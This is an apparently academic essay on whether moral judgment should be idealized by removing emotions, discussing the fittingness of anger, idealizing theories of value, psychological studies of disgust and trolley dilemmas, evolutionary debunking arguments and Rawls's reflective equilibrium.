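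Anger can also help people discover that someone has wronged them. Srinivasan traces this idea to the poet Audre Lorde, who wrote of anger as a source of "clarification", and lists the philosopher Alison Jaggar among those who developed it. Jaggar was interested in emotions that clash with what people around us consider normal. A secretary might laugh along with her boss's jokes about her and believe they are harmless, but feel angry on the way home. If she pays attention to her anger, she may notice that he never makes such jokes about the men. An idealization that started by removing every feeling at odds with her beliefs would remove her best clue that the jokes are not harmless.

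But a man who is angry that a woman was promoted over him may feel just as sure that he has discovered an injustice. We have to look at the jokes and the promotion to tell the two cases apart. Anger can give us a reason to look for an injustice, but its strength is little evidence of whether there is one.

Martha Nussbaum has made one of the most serious cases against anger. As Srinivasan explains it, Nussbaum thinks anger always involves wanting the wrongdoer to suffer. An angry person either believes that revenge will undo the harm, which is false, or wants to lower the wrongdoer's status, which is morally suspect. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls "Transition-Anger", which Roux (2025) describes in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse* as closer to compassionate hope. She wants angry people to move to it as quickly as possible.

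Only one of Nussbaum's two objections is clearly about whether anger is fitting. If angry people always believed that revenge would undo the harm, anger would always be unfitting. The objection about status appears to be moral, and inferring from it that anger is unfitting looks like the moralistic fallacy. D'Arms and Jacobson accused the philosopher Gabriele Taylor of this fallacy for suggesting that anger is never justified because it is wrong to care so much about what one is due. Yao reads Taylor more charitably, as meaning that getting one's due is not really important, so angry people are mistaken about what matters. Nussbaum could say the same about status, which would make her objection one about fittingness, but it is hard to believe that nobody should care about their status when others are treating them as inferior.

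Srinivasan denies that angry people always want revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed them may want the friend to understand how much it hurt. Understanding this would probably be painful for the friend, but the betrayed person would not be satisfied if the friend broke a leg instead. Ana seems to be angry in this way. It would not satisfy her if her brother lost money on the stock market, but it might if he admitted that he should have told her. Nussbaum could reply that this is closer to Transition-Anger, in which case she and Srinivasan may partly disagree about what to call anger. Nussbaum's argument would then give us no reason to remove what Ana feels.

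Paytas (2022) agrees in *Aptness Isn't Enough* that an accurate appraisal of wrongdoing has some justification, but argues that we ought to abandon anger anyway. Even if that is right, it is a conclusion about how people ought to feel. It gives us no reason to think Ana's anger misrepresents what her brother did, so we could not use it to build an idealized Ana who sees nothing to resent.

### Why correct a watch that sets the time?

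Fittingness gives sentimentalists a way to criticize emotions, but it does not explain why someone who thinks responses make things valuable should prefer idealized responses to actual ones. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch compared idealizing to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time did depend on the watch, whatever the watch showed would be correct, and there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if Ana's attitudes make things good for her, it is unclear what idealizing them would correct.

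One might answer that idealized attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, since we could invent many theories to match the results we already accept. One might also answer that people trust their judgments more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value and that informed people are better at finding it.

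Enoch concedes that his arguments don't refute a theory that admits ordinary thinking assumes independent values and proposes to replace that thinking with something better. This exception covers a lot, since Sobel points out that many well-known defenders of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, presented their theories this way.

Sobel also replies more directly that the idealization does have an independent fact to get right, but that fact is what an option would be like, not its value. The woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart is picturing a happy marriage she could not have. In Sobel's words, her desire is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". Telling her what the marriage would really be like lets us find out whether she wants that marriage without correcting her taste, just as a waiter can explain what is in a dish without correcting the diner's taste.

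Enoch objects that subjectivists have a special reason to care about actual desires, because they worry that a person's good could be alien to that person. Sobel answers that nobody feels alienated from good food just because they haven't tried it yet. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because it might give them new desires. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to base it on a fully informed self, whose desires are so hard to know. Enoch was not persuaded, and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

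I think Sobel's reply justifies giving people a more accurate understanding of their options, but nothing more. It does not explain why a moral judge should be impartial. Two brothers fighting over an inheritance may both know exactly what it would be like to have the money, and each may still want all of it.

### Correcting feelings to solve problems

Kauppinen answers Enoch by starting with the trouble that uncorrected feelings cause. Acting on them can leave us with "garish wallpaper, a broken marriage, or a distrustful community". These are bad by our own standards, because we already want to avoid them. So we learn to set aside some of our reactions and rely on people whose reactions cause less trouble. For Kauppinen, an ideal standpoint is the one that most reliably avoids this kind of problem, and we can look for it without assuming any independent truths about value.

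Different problems call for different standpoints. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that the main moral problem is conflict between people with competing goals, and that the best standpoint for avoiding it is that of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator with otherwise normal emotions, much like Smith's. The aesthetic problem is boredom and lack of inspiration, and the best standpoint is that of an experienced and unprejudiced critic. For problems of long-term self-interest, the best standpoint is the person's own, but with better information and more coherent desires.

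An emotion can therefore be fitting by one standard and unfitting by another. Kauppinen imagines a singer called Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. Admiring her is aesthetically fitting but morally unfitting, and we can't learn which standard to use by studying the nature of admiration. Similarly, the impartial spectator might endorse Ana's anger at her brother's secrecy, while her own informed self would rather she let it go. Kauppinen's theory can explain why these answers differ, but Ana can't use it to decide which to follow.

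Kauppinen also uses ideal standpoints to solve the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. He distinguishes between approving of someone's having an attitude and endorsing the attitude itself. To endorse it, an ideal judge has to favour what it essentially moves people to do. Admiration moves people to emulate the person they admire. The judge might be glad that someone saved a hundred lives by admiring Kim Jong-un, but would not want that person to succeed in behaving like him. Admiring him is therefore useful but not fitting.

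Kauppinen may let reasons of the wrong kind back in, because he chooses standpoints by how useful they are. If anger causes conflict, he would seem to have a reason to prefer a spectator who never gets angry, which sounds like Buckley's advice to Baldwin. A partial answer is that usefulness can help us choose the spectator, who can then judge Ana's anger by what her brother did. Similarly, we can choose a court's procedures because they keep the peace without letting the judge convict innocent people whenever that would keep the peace.

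But this does not explain why the spectator should be capable of anger at all. In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2013), Kauppinen argues that sanctioning impermissible behaviour in some way is central to morality. If nobody resented being cheated, cheats would have less reason to stop. A society without anger might have few quarrels because some members always gave in, and their goals would go unmet. This is a good case for a spectator who can feel resentment, but it applies to human beings as they are and would be weaker for people who could prevent cheating some other way.

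### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a similar question creates a dilemma for anyone who defines right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal judge.

The theorist has to describe the judge either in evaluative terms, such as fair and kind, or in non-evaluative terms, such as fully informed and calm. If fairness and kindness are good regardless of how anyone reacts, the theorist has assumed some of the values the theory was meant to explain. If the judge is only informed and calm, they might approve of something terrible, such as ethnic cleansing. Even if they never did, it would be unclear why we should care what they approve of. As the philosopher Mark Johnston put it, to report what someone would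 value under certain conditions is "not thereby to commend it".

Fittingness alone does not solve the problem. If we describe the ideal judge as someone who feels only fitting emotions, we can't then explain fitting emotions as the ones this judge would feel. McDowell and Wiggins accept this sort of circle, but others want the theory to explain more. Two recent discussions of *Rational Sentimentalism* press this point. *The alchemists* (2025) doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can base values on facts about human sentiments and still treat those values as fundamental. Berker's *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to human responses.

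Sobel and Kauppinen both try to describe the judge without using evaluative terms. Sobel can say that Ana has reason to care about her informed self's desires because they are her own and based on a true picture of her options. This works well for questions about her own good, but it gives her brother no reason to care. Kauppinen can say that people should care about the spectator's reactions because they want to live together without constant conflict. That answer applies to more people, but someone powerful enough to ignore everybody else may not have the problem the spectator is meant to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Russ Shafer-Landau, who presses the objection about terrible verdicts, admits that he has no conclusive argument that every non-evaluative description of a judge will produce them. The dilemma is therefore a serious difficulty for these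 theories, but it doesn't refute them.

### Removing emotions and disciplining them

Sobel's reply, like his taste test, supports correcting emotions and discounting them to some extent, but not removing them. Kauppinen's reply allows more interference with emotions, but mostly supports disciplining them. He describes a beggar who politely asks a rich man for a coin, gets a dismissive answer, and resents it. A bystander who sympathizes with both men will have conflicting feelings. The bystander could escape them by going for a drink with the rich man and forgetting about the beggar, but this would not resolve the conflict between the two men. Kauppinen recommends adjusting our sympathies so that anyone else who did the same could share them. This usually means weakening our sympathy for people who are close or similar to us and strengthening it for everyone else.

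Discipline can therefore mean feeling more. A friend of Ana's brother may need to feel more of Ana's resentment at his secrecy, and Ana may need to feel more of what it was like for him to pay for their mother's care alone. Kauppinen also thinks we should adjust our feelings to fit the facts. If a friend knows that the brother spent the money on care, it makes little sense for them to share Ana's anger at his supposed greed, however vividly they imagine being her.

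Kauppinen's reasoning could still justify removing a disposition that caused trouble and didn't help solve the problem at hand. Spite might be an example, but the reasoning would only justify excluding it from a particular standpoint. A moral spectator may have no use for spite, while a critic might need some acquaintance with it to appreciate a novel about a feud.

Enoch thinks the natural answer to why we should idealize is that idealized people are better at finding independent truths about value. This answer gives the broadest licence to remove emotions. If he is right, we should treat emotions like instruments, keeping the ones that help us find those truths, repairing the ones that sometimes mislead us, and discarding any that are usually wrong. Subjectivists cannot reason this way because they have no independent truths about value to test emotions against. A realist who wanted to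 remove Ana's anger would still have to show that angry people generally judge worse than calm ones.

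## Does psychology show that emotions distort moral judgment?

To show that emotions distort moral judgment, psychologists have to show that emotions change people's judgments and make them worse. Experiments can show that judgments change, but whether they get worse depends on whether the emotion is incidental, like anger left over from Ana's humiliating day at work, or integral, like her anger at her brother for deceiving her. Only her anger at the deception could help her see how bad it was.

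### Disgust from an unrelated source

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks most moral judgments come from quick flashes of feeling, and that people mainly use reasoning afterwards to defend them. One way to test this is to make people feel an emotion without changing the act they are judging. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that researchers usually choose disgust because people often feel it when nobody has done anything wrong, for example at rotting food. Anger, by contrast, usually involves the thought of an offence.

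In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized 64 people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word, which was "take" for some and "often" for others. Everyone then rated how wrong the acts in six stories were. In one story, a congressman "will take bribes" in one version and "is often bribed" in the other. Each person's word appeared in three of the stories they read. Among the 45 people who did not remember the hypnotic suggestion, the average wrongness rating was 73.9 out of 100 for stories with their word and 64.7 for the others.

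In a second experiment, with 63 people, the averages were closer, at 73.4 and 69.6. The researchers also added a story in which nobody did anything wrong. Dan, a student representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. Dan's average rating was 2.7 without the disgusting word and 14 with it. One participant wrote about him, "It just seems like he's up to something."

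Several philosophers have described this result as people condemning Dan. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, points out that 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". When May looked at each story separately, the difference was statistically significant for only two of the six in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second.

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, induced disgust with a bad smell, a filthy room, a disgusting memory or a film clip instead of hypnosis. Disgusted participants judged more harshly, but in three of the four experiments this was true only of people unusually aware of their own bodily sensations.

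### Later tests of the disgust effect

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments on disgust and moral judgment, 19 of them unpublished. Disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured positive results. When they corrected for this, the effect disappeared. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because someone made to work at a filthy desk to induce disgust may also be annoyed with the experimenter, and the annoyance could explain the harsher judgments.

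Bad tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who thinks moral judgments are emotions, gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water. The bitter drink made judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The average wrongness rating was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink. One analysis found harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after water, but people who had the sweet drink were just as harsh, which disgust can't explain.

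*From the GRIM archive* (2025), a blog post reanalysing the original data, adds that participants also rated how appalling each act was. The drinks made no statistically significant difference to these ratings, which the published article did not mention. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further studies, with 1,412 participants in total, that found no effect of disgust, even on people who were very aware of their bodies.

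A more recent meta-analysis reached a different conclusion. In *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) used 61 studies to estimate the effect of a passing feeling of disgust on moral judgment at 0.30 standard deviations. However, they included only peer-reviewed work found by October 2021, so they left out the kind of unpublished study in which Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect. Results also varied greatly between studies.

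Salvo and colleagues' most useful finding is that disgust directed at other people made judgments of other people much harsher, by 0.68 standard deviations in 12 studies, while disgust not directed at anyone had no detectable effect in eight studies. Disgust at a person may already include some disapproval. For example, one popular film clip shows a drug addict searching through a filthy toilet, and Landy and Goodwin suspect that viewers disapprove of him as well as feeling sick.

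Purely incidental disgust therefore seems to have little or no effect on moral judgment. The same may not be true of anger, which psychologists have studied less. Landy and Goodwin mention an experiment by Angelika Seidel and Prinz in which an irritating noise made people judge harmful and unfair acts more harshly. Ana's bad day at work may affect her moral judgment more than a bad smell would.

### People with unusual emotional reactions

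If emotions mainly distort judgment, people with weaker emotions should judge better. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) cite research on psychopaths and on patients with damage to the front of the brain as evidence that unpleasant feelings are part of why people condemn harm. But that doesn't settle whether people judge better with or without those feelings.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead important for social emotions such as guilt and compassion. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of villagers unless a parent smothers a crying baby. The patients were more likely to approve of such acts than 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. When violence served only selfish ends, the patients rejected it as firmly as the other participants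 did.

Thoughtful people disagree about whether to smother the baby, so we can't tell from this result who judged better. A study by Liane Young and colleagues (2010) is easier to interpret. They found that patients with the same kind of damage were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm people, including attempted murder. Suppose a woman puts what she believes is poison in a friend's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her for what she meant to do. Judging her more leniently doesn't seem like an improvement.

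These patients are also a poor model of a person without emotions. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had some of them play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks more like anger than indifference.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of guilt. In 1995 James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. If a teacher says that talking in class is allowed, most children accept that talking is all right. If the teacher says that hitting is allowed, they still think hitting is wrong. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not make this distinction and, surprisingly, treated the conventions as if they were moral rules. Blair suggested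 that they wanted to appear reformed.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but some components of the scores did, as did IQ.

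This result counts against the prediction, based on Shaun Nichols's theory, that Ana would come to see the rule against deceiving one's family as a convention if she lost her emotions. It does not refute the prediction, because the prisoners may simply have known which acts other people consider wrong. Psychopaths also differ from other people in more than emotion. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that they have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May agrees with Heidi Maibom that failures of reasoning explain psychopaths' moral judgments better than a lack of emotion does.

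### Feeling against calculation

Joshua Greene has studied cases in which emotions seem to conflict with calculation. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Philosophers call the objection to pushing *deontological* because it treats some acts as wrong even when they have the best results. Approving of pushing because five deaths are worse than one is a *utilitarian* judgment.

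Greene thinks people react emotionally against pushing and have to reason deliberately to overrule that reaction. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of nine people in each of two experiments. Dilemmas about close, personal harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than other dilemmas did. People who approved of such harm took longer to answer than those who rejected it.

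The reaction times turned out to be weak evidence. When Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them in 2009, they found that the difference came from a few dilemmas, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building, in which almost everyone quickly rejected the violence. Greene's group reported better evidence in 2008. A distracting task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian judgments rarer, though we might expect it to if those judgments depend on deliberate reasoning.

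Guy Kahane and colleagues (2012) noticed that in Greene's dilemmas the deontological answer was nearly always the intuitive one. They added cases in which the utilitarian answer comes more naturally, such as telling a lie to prevent harm. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong has to go against intuition to say that this lie is wrong. Kahane and colleagues concluded that the brain differences correspond to whether a judgment is intuitive or counterintuitive, not whether it is deontological or utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this conclusion as persuasive.

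Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested whether people reach utilitarian judgments by correcting an earlier deontological reaction. Participants first answered dilemmas under time pressure while remembering something unrelated, and then answered again with as much time as they wanted. When the final answer was utilitarian, the hurried answer had also been utilitarian in over 70% of cases, so most utilitarian judgments in these studies were not corrections. People seem to have both utilitarian and deontological intuitions, and the stronger one usually determines their answer.

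### The debunking argument

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used this research in a *debunking argument*, an argument that a judgment loses its support because of how it was caused. Singer presented a version in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Greene in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). Applied to the footbridge, it goes roughly as follows:

1. People object to pushing the man because of an emotional reaction to violence at close range.
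2. This reaction evolved among people who lived in small groups and could harm one another only at close range.
3. We have no reason to expect a reaction that evolved for those conditions to be a reliable guide to right and wrong today.
4. Judgments that depend on an unreliable reaction deserve no weight.
5. The objection to pushing the man therefore deserves no weight.

Greene and Singer think we can still trust the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, because it does not come from this kind of emotional reaction.

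A 2009 study by Greene and colleagues provides some evidence for the first premise. About a third of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while about three-fifths approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. This suggests that people object to muscular force, but not that an emotion is responsible. To show that emotions cause moral judgments, Greene relied heavily on the disgust experiments, which he called more "powerful and direct evidence" (quoted by May). Those experiments have mostly failed to replicate, which weakens this part of the argument.

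Evolution is also only one influence on what people feel. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, argue that emotions depend on goals, norms and values that come from genes, the environment and culture. They agree that emotions can be poorly suited to present conditions, but they judge this by whether an emotion helps people pass on their genes, which is not a moral standard. A woman who gives most of her income to distant strangers out of compassion may have fewer descendants as a result, yet Singer would hardly call her compassion a mistake.

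Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that brain research contributes almost nothing to the argument against moral intuitions. We can infer that a reaction to close violence is unreliable only if we assume that closeness makes no moral difference, and brain scans can't establish that assumption. If we accept it, we do so because it seems right when we think about it, so the argument against intuitions depends on an intuition.

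Greene replied in 2014 that experiments can reveal features that people didn't know they were responding to. Few people who object to pushing, for example, would say that the use of muscle makes it wrong. That is a fair reply, but on this version of the argument, a judgment is suspect because of the features it depends on, whether or not an emotion produced it. A calm judgment that depended on muscular force would be just as suspect, and an angry one might be fine if it depended on whether someone had lied.

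### Would concern for suffering survive?

Greene and Singer want to keep the belief that suffering is bad, but it has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Animals that hate pain avoid injury, and parents who can't bear their children's distress are more likely to keep them alive. Kahane argued in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that if an evolutionary origin discredits a judgment, it discredits many more judgments than the debunkers intend.

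Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered in 2012 that evolution does not easily explain impartial concern, the principle that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's, because caring about distant strangers does little to spread one's genes. They think people accept the principle because they can see by reasoning that it is true.

Kahane replied in 2014 that this leaves them with a dilemma, because the principle specifies whose good to count but not what is good. If evolution discredits our belief that suffering is bad, impartial people have no reason to prevent suffering. If we can defend that belief despite its origin, people who value loyalty to their families may be able to use the same defence.

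The most natural defence is that we know pain is bad because we have felt it. This is hard to deny, but anyone who accepts it is counting an evolved feeling as evidence of value, so they can't dismiss Ana's grief merely because grief evolved too. They could point out that grief, unlike pain, is about something else, in this case her mother's death, and so could misrepresent it. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that Ana's grief does so.

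The argument also has little force against an idealizing subjectivist. Ana may love her brother partly because such love helped her ancestors' families survive, but for a subjectivist this matters only if learning about it would make her stop caring about him. Most people who learn why humans love their siblings still love their own.

Greene has since defended a more modest principle, that we should not expect automatic reactions to work well on problems that are new to us, our culture and our species. This seems right, and it means that how far we should trust a person's feeling depends partly on what they have had a chance to learn.

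### Feelings that learn

Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that emotion is part of a learning system. Experience gives people feelings about situations, and these feelings change when things turn out better or worse than expected. A feeling can therefore respond to a good reason before the person can say what the reason is. In his 2020 paper, Railton describes how infants learn to predict other people's behaviour and work out what they want. By three or four, children question rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are unfair or harmful, so they don't seem to be merely repeating what adults have told them.

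A gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) illustrates Railton's idea. Participants chose cards from four decks, two of which offered big prizes but lost money in the long run. Before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, healthy participants began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to choose from them. Patients with ventromedial damage did neither, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out that those decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned healthy participants more carefully and found that they often understood the game earlier than Bechara's group had thought, so feelings may not precede knowledge by as much as the original study suggested. Still, if emotions only interfered with judgment, we would not expect the patients to do so badly.

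Railton also explains one of Haidt's best-known findings differently. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people said it was wrong but could not explain why, and Haidt concluded that they were making up reasons for a gut reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Railton replied that the siblings took a serious risk of emotional harm. We can disapprove of that risk even though no harm followed, just as we disapprove of a drunk driver who gets home safely. People may have sensed the risk to the siblings without being able to describe it.

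Landy and Goodwin describe a study that fits this explanation. Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers better than their feelings of disgust and sympathy did.

If Railton is right, having evolved does not make emotions unreliable in modern life, any more than it makes memory unreliable. Ana may have felt uneasy on the phone for months because her brother changed the subject whenever she mentioned the house. Her unease would have been good evidence that he was hiding something, even though human emotions did not evolve to deal with property sales.

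But people can learn the wrong lessons from experience. A boy who grew up in a slaveholding family might have learned contempt for enslaved people from years of living among them. He would have been unlikely to discover his mistake, because the people he looked down on could not safely correct him. Railton's view therefore gives us no reason to trust a feeling just because it comes from long experience. We also need to know whether the person would have found out if the feeling was wrong.

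### May's case for reasoning

May thinks that much of what Haidt attributes to emotion is fast, unconscious reasoning. In a 2018 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, he argues that people quickly take account of whether someone meant to cause harm and how closely involved they were. Emotions can help or hinder this process, for example by drawing attention to a victim, but they don't usually determine the verdict. If so, removing emotions would neither improve moral judgment as much as critics of emotion hope nor damage it as much as defenders fear.

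The weak effects of incidental disgust support May against Haidt, but they are little evidence about integral emotions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sentimentalism never depended on bad smells making people's judgments harsher. Sentimentalists' main evidence is that people condemn the sort of thing that ordinarily makes them angry. They can also accept that much reasoning comes before the emotion. For example, Ana had to work out who sold the house, and when, before she had anything to be angry about.

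In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with judging an act immoral. The link with disgust largely disappeared once the researchers separated immoral acts from acts that exposed people to germs. Changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets, for instance, is disgusting but kind. This suggests some emotions have much more to do with morality than others. But it can't settle the dispute between May and the sentimentalists, because the anger could be either a cause or a result of judging the act wrong.

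Studies of temperament have the same difficulty and another. Salvo and colleagues found that people who are easily disgusted make harsher moral judgments. But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that easily disgusted people judge competence and beauty differently too. They may simply react more strongly to everything. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against assuming that a passing emotion affects judgment in the same way as a lasting sensitivity to it.

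Even if May's theory of how people judge right and wrong is correct, it does not support deleting Ana's emotions. She would lose her reason to make peace along with her attachments, and the theory would not replace that reason.

### Discounting incidental emotions and testing integral ones

We have good reason to discount incidental emotions, however small their effects. Ana's humiliation at work has no bearing on what her brother did, so it should not affect her verdict at all. The experiments suggest that discounting such feelings will often change our judgments little, at least for disgust. But the experiments do not support removing the disposition behind an incidental emotion. The same tendency to get angry may lead Ana to snap at her brother after a bad day and also to notice when he treats her unfairly.

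Psychology has not shown that integral emotions generally distort moral judgment. People's reactions to harm seem to depend partly on things that matter, such as what someone intended, and partly on things that probably don't, such as whether that person used their hands. Studies of the patients who excused attempted murder suggest that weakening these reactions can make judgment worse, and nobody has shown that people who lack them judge better overall.

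But we can test an integral emotion by changing one fact at a time, as Greene did with the footbridge. Ana could imagine that her brother had told her about the sale in advance, with everything else the same. If her anger would disappear, it is a response to his secrecy, which is a good reason to be angry. She could then imagine that he had kept the sale secret but that she had never lived in the house. If she would feel nothing, her anger may have more to do with losing the house than with his deceiving her. She would then have a reason to blame him less, though her sadness about the house would not be a mistake.

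## Should reflective equilibrium leave out judgments made in strong emotion?

Ana can learn what her anger responds to by changing one fact at a time, but this only gives her judgments about particular cases. She may also want a general principle about what siblings owe each other. The best-known way to get from cases to principles is to adjust particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. The philosopher John Rawls named the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

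The method has roughly five steps:

1. A person notes the moral judgments they already make.
2. They set aside any they made under conditions that tend to cause mistakes. The rest are their *considered judgments*.
3. They look for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to new cases.
4. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less credible.
5. They repeat this until principles and judgments agree.

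The filter is the second step. Emotion can count against a judgment there or at the fourth step. A judgment set aside at the second step can't lead anyone to revise a principle, whereas one rejected in favor of a principle at the fourth step could have.

### What Rawls asked of a judgment

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls proposed to find principles for settling conflicts between people's interests by studying the verdicts of competent judges. These judges need only normal intelligence, but they must try to know their own emotional leanings and allow for them. They also need sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, either from their own lives or by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them.

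Rawls then set seven conditions for a considered judgment:

1. The judge will not suffer for the verdict, for example through punishment.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.
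7. The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because the verdict could not then be a fair test of that principle.

None of Rawls's conditions on considered judgments requires the judge to be calm. He justified the first two by saying that "fear and partiality" obstruct justice, but he meant a judge's fear of what would happen to them. He later remarked that nobody would trust principles drawn from the judgments of people "under strong emotional or physical duress". Yet he also said that the causes of considered judgments are irrelevant to his method, and he listed emotional attitudes among the possible causes. If a judge condemned a swindler because swindling disgusted her, her verdict could still count, as long as she had heard both sides and had nothing to fear or gain.

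Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* has a shorter list of conditions, which mentions emotion directly and drops the requirement that cases be real. People should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. They can discard judgments they make hesitantly, when "upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of Rawls's approach, lists being upset or frightened alongside being tired or intoxicated.

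That comparison suggests a fairly modest filter, since tiredness passes and a tired person can look at the question again in the morning. In the terms used earlier for Ana, Rawls discounts a state but keeps the disposition. He would set aside what she said on the day she learned of the sale but count what she thinks a month later, when she is calm and still loves her brother.

### Background theories

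People could bring their judgments and principles into agreement merely by making their prejudices consistent. Rawls therefore preferred a *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed this idea in a 1979 paper, reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996), partly to answer the charge that the method is only a disguised appeal to intuition.

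Daniels's version has three parts that must fit together: considered judgments, moral principles and background theories. The theories might concern what a person is, what morality does for a society, or how the mind works. Psychology can therefore give someone a reason to revise a judgment that has already passed the filter. For example, suppose someone reads gloomy news stories and then forms a firm opinion about how much a city should spend on flood defences. They might reconsider that opinion after learning how such stories affect people's estimates of risk.

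Daniels adds an *independence constraint*, which requires a background theory to support a principle on grounds at least partly separate from the judgments the principle already fits. Otherwise people could build a theory from those judgments and then count it as further support for the principle. The constraint also applies to theories about emotion, so calling a feeling unreliable only because it conflicts with a favourite principle gives that principle no extra support.

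### How a filter can choose the principle

Suppose someone starts with three judgments. In the trolley cases described earlier, they think it is permissible to divert the trolley from five people onto one, but wrong to push a person into its path. They also think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. They feel strong aversion to pushing the person and killing the patient, but not to diverting the trolley. They are considering two principles.

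| Judgment | Strong aversion? | "Minimize deaths" | "Do not use a person as a means" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley is permitted | No | Fits | Fits |
| Pushing a person is wrong | Yes | Conflicts | Fits |
| Killing the patient is wrong | Yes | Conflicts | Fits |

The principle "do not use a person as a means" allows diverting the trolley because the five would be saved even if nobody were on the other track. It forbids pushing a person or taking a patient's organs because those acts save the five only by using somebody's body. This principle fits all three judgments, while "minimize deaths" fits only the first.

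Suppose the person filters out the two judgments that come with strong aversion. "Minimize deaths" then fits all the remaining judgments. The rival principle still fits them, but no longer fits better. It only permits diverting the trolley, whereas "minimize deaths" gives a reason to do it and is easier to apply. The person will probably choose "minimize deaths" and may think that the method supported it, although the filter removed all the evidence against it.

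This filter differs from Rawls's. Someone can calmly find the idea of pushing a person to their death abhorrent, so all three judgments can count under his 1971 conditions. His 1951 conditions exclude all three because the cases are hypothetical. Excluding exactly two requires a filter on the causes of judgments, which the 1951 paper treated as irrelevant.

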